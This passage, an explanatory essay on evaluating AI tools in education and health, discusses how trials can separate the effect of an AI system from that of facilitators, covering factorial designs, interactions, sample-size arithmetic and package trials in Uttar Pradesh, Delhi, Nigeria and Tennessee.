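# When an AI system's benefit depends on supporting staff who may be withdrawn

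## What supporting staff do, and why their removal matters

Many AI systems are introduced with staff who support their use. For example, an assistant helps a class log in to a learning program, or a nurse reads a warning on a screen and calls the doctor. These people are usually working when researchers test the system, so the measured benefit comes from the system and the staff together, and part of it may disappear if the staff leave.

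A trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh suggests how much can depend on supporting staff. All 83 government boarding schools in the trial had free access to Khan Academy, a website of mathematics exercises and videos. Researchers randomly chose 28 of them and offered each an assistant whose only job was to make sure pupils used the site. Pupils in those schools practised for an average of 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in the other schools (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*).

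In cases like this, how much of the measured benefit is the system's own effect, meaning the change in outcome from adding the system while staffing stays the same? And are the staff likely to stay after the trial ends?

The second question matters because the staff can be the expensive part. The Uttar Pradesh programme cost about $14 per pupil over seven months. The software was free, and 61 percent of the money went on the assistants' pay and training, so a department looking for savings would probably look there first. Oreopoulos and colleagues note that when Mindspark, another Indian programme, cut back its assistants' presence, use at first fell by about half. It is largely unclear how governments could keep use up with the staff they already have, and VoxDev, a development economics site, calls for more research on this.

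### Five kinds of support work

A facilitator is a person whose work helps others use a system or act on its output. Facilitators' duties fall roughly into five kinds.

The simplest job of supporting staff is to get the system used, which includes finding a slot in the timetable, charging the tablets and resetting forgotten passwords. In the school year before the Uttar Pradesh trial, nobody had this as their main job. Teachers got training, a helpline and an awards scheme, but they had to enrol every pupil on the platform themselves and fit the sessions in among competing programmes. Only 44 percent of the 27,309 registered pupils logged in at least once that year, according to *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial. The assistants who came the following year put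 two sessions a week into each class's timetable and followed up on electricity and internet faults.

Motivating users is a separate job. An after-school worker does it by asking a child how far she got last time and what she will try today. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing motivation alone, with an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. Human tutors, some of them middle-school pupils, sat with groups of two to five children. They encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but gave no reading lessons. Children with a human tutor used the platform for one to four minutes a week more than children working alone, and their reading scores did not improve. Both districts had set time aside for the sessions, yet in most weeks the typical child did not use the platform at all. Encouragement may do little where sessions do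 not reliably happen.

Other facilitators interpret or relay output. At Duke University's hospital, a program called Sepsis Watch estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, every hour. A nurse follows the results on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor, who does not see the screen, about every patient at high risk. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the hospital uses a nurse because an earlier system sent pop-up alerts straight to front-line staff, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 percent of them. At the threshold the hospital chose for Sepsis Watch, only about one high-risk flag in five was correct, so a good deal depends on how the nurse presents the case.

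Checking and correcting output is closer to editing. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in five British secondary schools in which LearnLM, a Google language model, drafted chat messages to pupils who had got a mathematics question wrong. A human tutor reviewed each draft before it was sent. The tutors passed 76.4 percent of the drafts with at most two characters changed. When they reviewed their edits, they found only five factual errors and nothing harmful in 3,617 drafts. But 44.3 percent of the edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience, and another 19.5 percent changed the tone. An evaluator who counted only errors would have put the tutors' contribution near zero. We don't know whether the edits helped pupils learn, because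 no pupil in the trial received LearnLM's messages without a tutor's review.

The last kind of work is adapting routines around the system, as when a ward moves its handover meeting so that somebody is free to look at the new screen. Duke's hospital created a full-time post to work with the clinicians and departments that the tool affected, but much of this work is unplanned. Nurses there began reading a patient's full record before they rang the doctor, so that they could answer questions, although the designers had never asked them to. In a study of the hospital published by Data & Society, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call the nurses' share of this "repair work" and describe it as often hidden and undervalued. It included the delicate task of bringing risk scores to doctors who ranked above them. A manager can easily cut this kind of work by accident, because no job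 description mentions it.

One person often does several of these jobs. The Uttar Pradesh assistants ran the timetable, handed out badges and earphones for steady practice, and chose the pupils' exercises, switching for about six weeks to courses that filled gaps from earlier years. A trial that adds such an assistant cannot show which duty produced the benefit, so a school that later keeps only some of the duties cannot know whether it kept the ones that helped.

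### Facilitators, users and safety supervisors

An ordinary user works with a system on their own task, like the pupil practising fractions, while a facilitator helps with someone else's. The distinction is less clear in practice. Sendak and colleagues call the Duke nurses the "primary end users" of Sepsis Watch, and the nurses did handle the tablet. But only the doctor could diagnose sepsis and start treatment, so for that decision the nurses were facilitators.

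A safety supervisor's job is to prevent harm. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, AI Act site) requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it, while staying alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to the EU Council's statement of June 2026, carried in the EEAS notice *Artificial Intelligence*. Article 14 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not require anyone to make the system useful, so an organisation could comply and still dismiss the person who gets the class logged in.

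The British tutors held all three roles. They were users because LearnLM's drafts let them help several pupils at a time, which 82.4 percent of them named as its most useful feature. They were facilitators when they cut short a line of questions for an exasperated teenager, and safety supervisors because they approved every message before it was sent. If a school later judged the model safe enough to run without tutors, it would drop a safety check it may no longer need, but it would also lose the tutors' adjustments to pacing and tone.

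### Terms from the trials

In a randomised trial, participants are assigned by lottery either to get an intervention or to join a control group. With enough participants, the groups will be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them comes from the intervention or from chance. The trial measures the effect of the intervention compared with whatever the control group has instead. The control schools in Uttar Pradesh had the same software, so that trial measured the effect of the assistants. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khan Academy together with Khanmigo, its language-model tutor, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Their control group had ordinary remedial lessons, often with other mathematics software, so the trial estimated the effect of swapping one programme for another.

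A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups rather than individuals. This suits an assistant that serves a whole school, since researchers cannot easily give it to every second pupil. The Tennessee trial randomly assigned 53 year groups. Results from such trials are less precise because pupils in one school share teachers and circumstances, so a thousand pupils from ten schools provide less information than a thousand chosen individually.

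Trials use different tests, so researchers compare their effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. A gain of 0.44 SD moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual effect of mathematics software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD and that of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD.

Any such estimate carries some error from chance. If a trial were repeated many times and a 95 percent confidence interval calculated each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true effect. In its broader sample, the Uttar Pradesh trial found a gain of 0.326 SD, with an interval of about 0.11 to 0.54, so the true gain could be fairly modest or very large. When an interval includes zero, there may have been no effect, but the trial has not proved that. The LearnLM trial reports Bayesian credible intervals, which have a 95 percent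 probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model's assumptions.

The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone the lottery assigned to an intervention, whether or not they used it. In the second year in Tennessee, it was about 0.08 SD. The estimate for a pupil who took part all year was higher, at 0.14 SD, because some assigned pupils left the remedial sessions as they improved. A school board deciding whether to buy mostly needs the lower figure, since its own pupils will also come and go.

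Dose is how much people use the system. More is not always better. In *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning*, Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues (2023) assigned about 6,000 Russian third-graders to 45 minutes a week of learning software, 90 minutes or none, and the two doses brought similar gains. Very low doses make a trial's results hard to interpret. The provider of the American reading tutor says that pupils typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week, but children working alone averaged two minutes in one district and five in the other. Carly Robinson, the reading tutor study's lead author, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that the trials "never really got close enough" to the necessary dose to find out whether the tutoring works.

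Trials of "an AI tutor" often test a package, meaning the system and its supporting staff together as one intervention. For example, the registered plan for the Tennessee study, the AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring*, included compulsory teacher training, regular meetings with coaches, and a project manager to organise those meetings and visits to the schools.

### Which systems count

The OECD defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works out from its input what predictions, recommendations, content or decisions to produce. This covers learning software that uses a pupil's answers to pick the next exercise, robots whose sensors drive their reactions to touch or voice, prediction models like Sepsis Watch, and language models like Khanmigo. Online therapy programmes are borderline cases, since many lead every patient through much the same lessons. Khan Academy as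 the Uttar Pradesh schools used it is also borderline, because assistants assigned the content. Both are worth including because some of the most careful experiments on support staff used similarly simple technology.

Findings may not carry over from one kind of system to another. Pupils benefit from exercise software by practising, so a staff member who makes sure they put in the time has done much of what is needed. With a language-model tutor, pupils also have to talk to it. The staffed, compulsory sessions in Tennessee produced about 30 extra minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, but the median pupil sent no messages to Khanmigo, the platform's tutor, on two-thirds of the days they practised. With a prediction model, time spent using it hardly matters, and the benefit depends on whether somebody acts on the warning in time.

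The products change as well. In January 2026, midway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open without a click, which takes over a little of what a facilitator might do. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and tutors might need to correct a newer model's pace less often than the British tutors did in 2025. The setting would matter even if the software were identical. The Uttar Pradesh assistants worked in boarding schools, where pupils are present all day, while staff at an after-school club in an American district have much less time with pupils.

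## How the system's effect can be separated from the staff's

A school can have the AI system, a facilitator, both, or neither. Most trials observe only two of these four conditions. Whether a school considering cutting its facilitator can learn anything from the result depends on which two the trial observed.

### The four conditions

Write Y(a, f) for the average outcome, say a test score. The letter a is 1 if the school has the system and 0 if it does not, and f works the same way for the facilitator, so Y(1,0) is the average score with the system alone. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because they describe how the same pupils would do under each condition, although each pupil experiences only one. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, set out how to analyse trials with several on-or-off factors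 in these terms. Six comparisons matter here:

- Package effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)
- System's effect with staff: Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)
- System's effect without staff: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
- Staff's effect with the system: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)
- Staff's effect without the system: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- Interaction: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The interaction is the system's effect with staff minus its effect without them. Rearranging the terms shows that it also equals the staff's effect with the system minus their effect without it. It is zero when the combined effect of the system and staff is the sum of the effects each has alone.

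Here are invented scores for two worlds.

| | Neither | Staff only | System only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 50 | 54 | 51 | 60 |
| Second world | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The package raises scores by 10 points in both. In the first world the system adds 6 points where there is a facilitator (60 − 54) and 1 point where there is none (51 − 50), so the interaction is 5. A school that dismissed its facilitator would drop from 60 to 51 and lose nine of its ten points. In the second world the facilitator contributes nothing, and the school could dismiss her at no cost to its pupils. A trial of both against neither would find 50 and 60 in either world, and enrolling more pupils would only make the estimate of 10 more precise. (Nor could it rule out a third world, with scores of 50, 60, 50 and 60, in which the system does nothing at all.)

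In the first world, "the effect of the system" has no single value until somebody specifies the staffing. If a district keeps facilitators in a share p of its schools, and those schools are typical, the system's average effect across the district is 1 + 5p points, or 3 points when 40 percent of schools have facilitators. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (2023), a guideline for trials that vary two or more things at once, asks researchers to specify, when they define one factor's effect, how they treat the others.

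Interactions can also be negative. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two sets of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. Of those who got neither set, 41 percent were not smoking a month later. The figure was 43 percent with either set alone but 31 percent with both, an interaction of −14 percentage points. A facilitator could also reduce a system's benefit, for example by answering questions that the software sets for the pupil to work through.

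The formulas above use differences, and using ratios can give a different answer. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group of patients and from 4 to 10 percent in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, so anyone deciding where to put limited money or staff needs the differences.

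The staff-only condition can be hard to define. If an assistant's job is to help pupils log in, that job doesn't exist in a school without the software. Researchers have to invent a substitute task, such as supervising exercises on paper, and the system's measured effect then depends partly on how good the substitute is. A school that already has the system and wants to know what it would lose by cutting the assistant needs only Y(1,1) and Y(1,0), the outcomes of using the system with and without the assistant.

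### What each design measures

| Design | Comparison | Result in the first and second worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Package against usual practice | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 10 and 10 |
| Same staff in both arms | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 6 and 10 |
| Look-alike device | Working system against a dummy, with equal staffing | Depends on the dummy and the staffing |
| System in both arms, staff added to one | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 9 and 0 |
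| Full factorial | All four conditions | Every effect, including interactions of 5 and 0 |
| Randomised withdrawal or tapering | Staff kept against staff removed or reduced | 9 and 0, if the past presence of staff leaves no trace |
| Multiphase optimisation | Several support tasks, each switched on or off | Depends on the tasks |

A trial of the whole package suits a buyer who will copy everything, including the staff. Putting the same staff in both arms isolates the system's own effect, but the result is easy to misread. In the first world, such a trial would correctly report an effect of 6 points, but a school that bought the system without a facilitator would get 1.

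A look-alike device helps with a different problem, which is that people may respond to a gadget's novelty or to the fuss around it. Researchers have, for example, compared a robotic seal with the same toy with its robotic functions switched off. Good dummies are hard to make for software. Chow, You and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Treatment and Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, gave 209 women who had had breast cancer a set of self-help apps with exercises and daily tips, and gave another 104 an app that only provided information. The information app sent no reminders, and the typical woman given it stopped opening it after the first week. In the self-help group, the typical woman was still using the apps three days a week in week eight. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of the apps' content with the effect of how much they prompted women to use them.

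A trial can measure what staff add to a system by giving everyone the system and only one arm the staff. The Uttar Pradesh trial and the second stage of Chow and colleagues' trial both did this. After a week, Chow and colleagues identified the 72 women who had opened the self-help apps on fewer than six days, then randomized them again and offered half a coach. The coaches phoned and texted about obstacles to using the apps and were instructed not to give therapy. Over the remaining seven weeks, coached women used the apps on an average of 27.5 days, compared with 24.0 for the others. Their depression scores were about 4 points lower than the others' at eight weeks, on a scale of 0 to 24, but did not differ significantly at six or twelve months.

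This design saves money by paying for staff only where use is weak. But nobody in the information group got a coach, so the trial cannot show whether a friendly phone call would have helped without the apps. This gap would matter to a clinic that wanted to keep the coaches and drop the apps, but not to one that wanted to drop the coaches.

Trials can also vary the amount of support. In *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions* (2025), depressed students all received the same mindfulness app, and some were randomly assigned to a single 90-minute orientation session in person. Those students used the app more. Some of them also joined a peer accountability group, but this did not significantly increase use further. If that pattern held elsewhere, an organisation could keep a cheap introduction and drop the continuing support.

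A full factorial trial tests all four combinations of system and support. One example comes from British hospitals' audits of blood transfusion, which involve no AI but have a similar structure. Walwyn and colleagues describe how each trial in the AFFINITIE programme assigned about 130 hospital trusts to ordinary or enhanced reports on their performance, and to ordinary or enhanced support for the staff responding to those reports. Comparing enhanced with ordinary support is a common compromise because a hospital can rarely remove support altogether, but it means that f = 0 stands for less support rather than none.

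The same problem can be harder to spot. *Optimizing Engagement With a Smartphone App to Prevent Violence Against Adolescents* (2025) reports a trial of a parenting app in 16 Tanzanian communities. Some communities had facilitator-led WhatsApp groups and others were "self-guided", but the trial also varied the app's design and the digital training. The trial's protocol, *Optimising engagement in a digital parenting intervention to prevent violence against adolescents* (2023), explains that unguided programmes are cheaper and easier to spread but tend to be worse at keeping users, and that nobody knew how much guidance was enough.

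Yet even the self-guided parents had help. According to *Who Is (Not) Engaging With a Digital Parenting Intervention in Tanzania?* (2026), staff in every community met parents in small groups, helped them install the app, set up each phone and guided them through the main features. The trial therefore did not test what would happen if a ministry only put the app in an online store.

Withdrawal trials start with the staff in place and decide at random who loses them, or who loses them first. In *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*, Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017) removed weekend physiotherapy, social work and similar services from 12 wards in two Melbourne hospitals, one ward after another in random order. They set limits beforehand on how much harm they would accept, such as a rise of 2 percentage points in unplanned readmissions. Patients stayed an average of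 6.3 days without the services and 5.5 days with them. The researchers then brought back a redesigned service, ward by ward, and this time stays were longer with it, at 5.9 days against 5.0.

The new service may have been worse than the old one. Haines and colleagues also suggest that staff may have needed time to adjust to each change, in which case the trials partly measured disruption. Pupils who lose a facilitator may do worse than pupils who never had one, because of the disruption, or better, because they keep up habits she taught them. Researchers therefore need to follow people long enough to see whether an early drop lasts. There was such a drop in Rajasthan when Mindspark's assistants were around less. Tapering, which reduces staff hours in steps, can also show roughly the staffing level at which use begins to fall.

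Multiphase optimisation is useful when facilitators do several jobs at once. Linda Collins and colleagues developed it to build programmes from parts that have each been shown to help. Researchers first choose candidate parts and specify a constraint, such as staff time. They then test the parts in a randomised factorial trial, pick the best combination that fits the constraint, and usually test that combination against a control group.

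*Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization* (Guastaferro, Moucheraud and colleagues, 2025) works through an imaginary programme to get clinics to offer help with stopping smoking. Clinics get one supervision visit or three, with or without a treatment guide, a redesigned workflow and extra training, which makes 16 combinations. In the invented results, three visits with all the other supports reach 100 percent of clients, and a single visit reaches 75 percent. The imaginary team chooses the single visit because clinicians' time is short. A real team could vary timetabling, encouragement and technical help in a school in the same way.

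### How many people a trial needs

Trials with four cells are rarer than their usefulness would suggest, and the main reason is arithmetic. Take a trial with N pupils, a quarter of them in each condition, and suppose that individual scores vary around each condition's average with standard deviation σ. The average of n scores then has a variance of σ²/n. A main effect is the system's effect averaged over staffed and unstaffed pupils. It compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

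√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample. Chance errors accumulate whether one adds the averages or subtracts them, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so halving one takes four times as many pupils. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times the sample, and an interaction half as large needs sixteen times.

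Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows that a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has about a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If researchers do find a statistically significant interaction in such a trial, their estimate will on average be more than three times the true value.

Some textbooks seem to contradict this by saying that a factorial trial estimates interactions as precisely as main effects. Walwyn and colleagues trace the disagreement to a definition. In the 1930s the statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the two effects, which also halves its standard error. By that definition the interaction in the first world is 2.5 rather than 5, but it is just as hard to detect. Guastaferro and colleagues' remark that a factorial trial need not be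 much larger than an ordinary one holds if the trial is looking for effects of the same size. Yates's halved interaction is as large as the main effect only when the full interaction is twice the main effect.

That may be less far-fetched for support staff than for most things. Gelman's factor of sixteen assumes a treatment that works fairly steadily for everyone, but a system that nobody opens without a facilitator has no effect in unstaffed schools. The interaction is then twice the main effect, and the same sample is enough to detect both. The first world lies between these two cases. The system's main effect there is 3.5 points, the average of 6 and 1, and detecting the interaction of 5 points takes about twice the sample that the main effect needs. That main effect isn't much use, since it is wrong for both staffed and unstaffed schools.

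Suppose individual scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 25 points, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The true effect must then be 2.8 times its standard error. A package trial needs about 200 pupils to detect an effect of 10 points, while detecting the 5-point interaction takes about 3,100. But a trial with the system in both arms needs only about 240 pupils to detect the 9 points the facilitator adds. An education authority that only wants to know what it would lose by cutting staff can therefore save a great deal of money by not estimating the interaction.

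In the second world, the facilitator adds nothing, but this is harder to show. A small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence, because researchers would need about 4,900 pupils to show that removing her reduces the benefit by no more than 2 points. Showing that staff matter can therefore take far fewer pupils than showing that they don't, and an organisation that cuts staff after a small trial has found "no significant difference" is taking a bigger risk than it may realise.

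These figures ignore the clustering of users around facilitators. If m users share a facilitator and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average is σ²/m multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This multiplier is the design effect, and the sample has to grow by the same factor. With 30 pupils per facilitator and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The package trial's sample rises from 200 pupils to roughly 760, or 26 classes, and the sample for the interaction rises from 3,100 to about 12,200, or more than 400 classes. The researchers have to find more facilitators, because enlarging the classes would hardly help. At that correlation, even an enormous class provides no more information than ten unrelated pupils.

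Facilitators also differ in skill, so a trial with few of them may measure those individuals' skill rather than the effect of facilitation. Two coaches did all the coaching in Chow and colleagues' trial. In Tanzania, 16 communities were divided among eight combinations of guidance, design and training, about two communities for each.

Researchers sometimes choose a factorial design to save on participants rather than to detect an interaction. If two treatments do not interact, a trial can test both with the number of participants needed to test one. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (2025) warns that a single trial generally cannot achieve both aims, because a trial sized to save on participants will be too small to detect an interaction. The assumption of no interaction is also hard to defend for facilitators, since organisations usually hire them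 to make the system work better.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether testing for interactions is worth the trouble. Walwyn and colleagues recount that in 1935 Jerzy Neyman called interactions between two factors "practically undetectable". Yates replied that only factorial experiments could assess them, and that researchers should expect to learn about them from a series of experiments. He later compared people who test one factor and guess at the rest to ostriches. Both had a point, and for support staff, a series of modest trials in different districts may be the most that anyone will fund.

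### Why usage records are a poor substitute

Adjusting for usage afterwards may seem like an adequate substitute for the extra arms, because software logs who used it and for how long. An analyst might compare staffed and unstaffed pupils who practised for the same time, and treat any remaining difference as what the staff contribute beyond getting pupils to use the software.

An invented example shows how this adjustment goes wrong. Half the pupils are keen and would score 60 without practice, and the other half would score 50. Practice adds 5 points. With a facilitator, all the pupils practise and the average is 60. Without one, only the keen pupils practise and the overall average is 57.5, so the facilitator raises the average by 2.5 points. But among pupils who practised, the average is 60 with a facilitator and 65 without, so the facilitator appears to lower scores. The adjustment compares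 all the staffed pupils with only the keen unstaffed ones, so the lottery no longer makes the groups comparable.

In real data, analysts can try to correct for keenness, but different corrections can give different answers. In *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, Sales and Pane (2018) used three methods to study whether asking for hints helped students in one trial of Cognitive Tutor, an adaptive algebra program. They had data on 5,026 students. They first matched students who often asked for hints with similar students who seldom did, and the frequent askers did worse. Mediation analysis, which separates the part of a program's effect that runs through an intermediate step from the rest, also suggested that hints lowered scores.

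Their third method, principal stratification, sorts students, including those in the control group, by how they would behave if they had the program, and then compares the program's effect across these types. It gave a 75 percent probability that students inclined to ask for hints gained more from the program than others did. Sales and Pane point out that the results can all be true, because such students might gain more for some other reason. But the first two methods assume that the researchers have measured every important difference between frequent and infrequent askers, and the third relies on modelling assumptions that researchers cannot fully check against the data. Anyone analysing facilitators and minutes of use would have to choose between the same kinds of assumptions.

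Whether dose appears to rise or fall with human support can depend on how it is measured. *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* (2023) reviewed trials of online depression programmes. About 47 percent of people with human support finished all the modules, compared with 29 percent without it, but those with support spent slightly less time on the programmes (3.8 hours against 4.2). These figures come from different studies with different users, so they do not measure the effect of support. Still, an analyst who adjusted for hours might reach the opposite conclusion about that effect from one who adjusted for modules.

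Staff can also help in ways that logs don't record. In Chow and colleagues' trial, women with a coach used the apps on about three and a half more days (14 percent) than those without one, and their depression scores at eight weeks were 4 points lower. The apps showed no advantage over the information app for depression at that point. The extra days of use seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. The phone calls themselves may have helped, or chance may have inflated the result, since the researchers made this comparison after the fact and only 34 women had a coach.

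Still, budget-holders need forecasts, and multiplying the dose by the effect per hour sometimes gives a fair one. In Uttar Pradesh, the gain of 0.326 SD came with about 40 extra minutes of practice a week, or roughly 0.08 SD for every ten minutes. If a cut in the assistants' hours halved practice to about 24 minutes a week, pupils would still practise about 17 minutes more than those in the control schools, and the forecast gain would be about 0.13 SD.

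This forecast is reasonable if the staff work only by increasing time on the system, if each extra minute is worth about the same, and if the new dose lies within the range that the trial covered. It also helps that a lottery created the difference in practice time, so keen pupils are not being compared with reluctant ones. The Uttar Pradesh assistants don't quite meet the first condition, because they also chose the exercises. The second is doubtful too, because the single and double doses in Bettinger and colleagues' Russian trial produced similar gains. More than 0.13 SD would remain after the cut if the early minutes are worth the most, and less if pupils need some minimum amount before they benefit. The method is of little use for a warning system like Sepsis Watch, where hours of use hardly matter.

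### Is the package the real intervention?

Some researchers think separating the system's effect from the staff's is artificial. In *Perspectives of Clinical Researchers on Engagement With Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), one interviewee describes the intervention as "the technology plus the support and context for technology use". On this view, testing a reading program without the person who runs the session leaves out part of the intervention.

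The interaction gives this objection some force. In the first world, 1 of the ten points comes from the system alone, 4 come from the staff alone, and 5 appear only when both are present and so can't be assigned to either. Someone who adds the system last will credit it with 6 points, and someone who adds it first will credit it with 1, so no single figure is the correct share of the benefit due to the AI.

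But a buyer who plans to change the staffing needs the score for the system alone, which a package trial never measures. Dismissing the facilitator lowers the school's score from 60 to 51 in the first world, however one divides the credit, and changes nothing in the second. The interviewee who regarded the package as the intervention was in fact running a trial to find out whether coaching added anything.

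Testing only the package is sometimes the better choice. Wolbers, Heemskerk and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments*, defended such a trial for tuberculous meningitis, a rare and often fatal infection. The trial combined a higher dose of one drug with the addition of another, and 750 patients were enough to test the combination. Separating the two drugs' effects would have taken at least 6,000 patients, and detecting an interaction in which either drug alone worked as well as both would have taken 12,000, which was more than could be recruited.

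But Wolbers and colleagues attached conditions to their defence. Both parts should test the same broad idea, and it should be likely that either both work or neither does, with at most a moderate interaction between them. Neither part should cost much more than the other. Support staff often fail this last condition, as in Uttar Pradesh, where the assistants were the main cost.

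## Trials that test the system and its staff as one package

Four randomised trials, in Delhi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Tennessee, provide some of the best evidence that adaptive software and AI tutors can raise pupils' scores. In all four, every group that used the system did so in sessions that an adult ran. The table shows which of the four conditions each trial observed. "Staff" here means adults running the kind of session in which pupils used the system, so a teacher giving an ordinary lesson does not count.

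| Trial | System and staff | System only | Staff only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | Adaptive software plus an instructor, after school | Missing | Missing | No extra teaching |
| Nigeria | Chatbot plus a guiding teacher, after school | Missing | Missing | No extra teaching |
| Sierra Leone | Chatbot in structured, teacher-led lessons | Missing | Missing | Ordinary lessons |
| Tennessee | Exercise software with an AI tutor, in staffed remedial sessions | Missing | Similar sessions, often with other software | Missing |

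A school cannot learn from any of these trials what would happen if it kept the system but lost the adult. However, some rule out more alternative explanations for the gains than others do.

### Extra sessions compared with none

The Delhi trial is the oldest and predates today's language models. It tested Mindspark, software that adjusts its exercises to each pupil's level, at after-school centres where free places were awarded by lottery. The centres offered 90-minute sessions six days a week, and pupils spent half of each session on the software and half in a group of 12 to 15 with an instructor. Pupils who lost the lottery got no extra teaching. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports that after four and a half months, winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than losers. Winners attended for about 50 days on average, or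 some 75 hours, so the gain could have come from the software, the instructor or the extra study.

In the 2016 working-paper version of *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan and colleagues describe the programme as "bundled by design", but they think a substantial part of the gain came from the software. Pupils in the same grade could be five or six grade levels apart in what they knew, and the software could give each one suitable work. The instructors taught mixed groups and didn't need any particular schooling, though they had to pass a very basic test.

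Muralidharan and colleagues also point to a separate trial in Delhi by Berry and Mukherji, in which pupils had two hours of group tuition a day without any software. After a year, the tuition had no significant effect. This result serves as a substitute for the staff-only condition missing from the Mindspark study, and makes it less likely that the instructors' teaching alone produced Mindspark's gains. But those tutors kept to the syllabus for each grade, which was well above what many pupils could manage, so they weren't doing quite the same job as Mindspark's instructors.

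The pattern of gains in mathematics also suggests that the software, rather than the instructors, produced them. The software mostly set work below the pupils' school grade, and pupils improved on questions of that kind. They did no better on questions at their own grade level or in their school mathematics exam, where good exam preparation by the instructors should have helped. But the instructors also went over primary-school basics, so they could have contributed to the gains on easier questions.

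Even if the instructors were mediocre teachers, they may still have contributed a great deal as facilitators, for example by getting children to attend. According to the company behind Mindspark, their primary role was to keep pupils to the programme, encourage regular attendance and help with homework and exams.

The program would cost much less if the software worked without supporting staff. The pilot cost about $150 per pupil a year, while Muralidharan and colleagues expected the software and its technical support to cost less than $2 at scale. The gain of 0.37 SD was measured in the $150 version. The researchers warned that the results might not hold in schools at scale and called for further trials.

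The Nigerian trial had a similar structure but used a language model. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme in Benin City, with places assigned by lottery among volunteers from the first year of senior secondary school. Over six weeks in 2024, the programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer, with about 30 in a session. Their teachers, who had three days' training, supplied an opening prompt, walked around to keep the conversations on topic, and closed with a discussion, but did not teach English directly. The control group had only its normal lessons.

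Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who did not. They also scored 0.21 SD higher in the ordinary school exam, which covered the whole year's material, so the benefit went beyond the topics of the sessions. The headline figure of 0.31 SD is less useful here because it comes from a test that also covered AI and digital skills, which pupils practised in the sessions.

Only 64 percent of pupils assigned to the programme and 50 percent of the control group took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues estimated how much this difference in test-taking could have distorted the result, and the effect stayed positive even under cautious assumptions. A World Bank analytics team later reproduced the calculations, according to De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025).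 Neither check can identify which part of the programme produced the effect.

De Simone and colleagues credit the "intervention as a whole". They doubt that extra time with teachers explains the gain on its own, because tutoring usually achieves little in large groups. This is a reasonable argument against the teachers having produced the gain alone, but it is no reason to think that Copilot could have. It also doesn't account for the extra practice, since the programme offered up to 18 hours of additional English.

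They suggest that future trials add a group that gets one-to-one tutoring from teachers without technology. That would be a good test of whether Copilot is better value than a tutor. For a school that wants to know which part of the programme it needs, a closer comparison would be the same sessions with the same teachers, using a workbook instead of Copilot.

### Sierra Leone: the same lesson time, used differently

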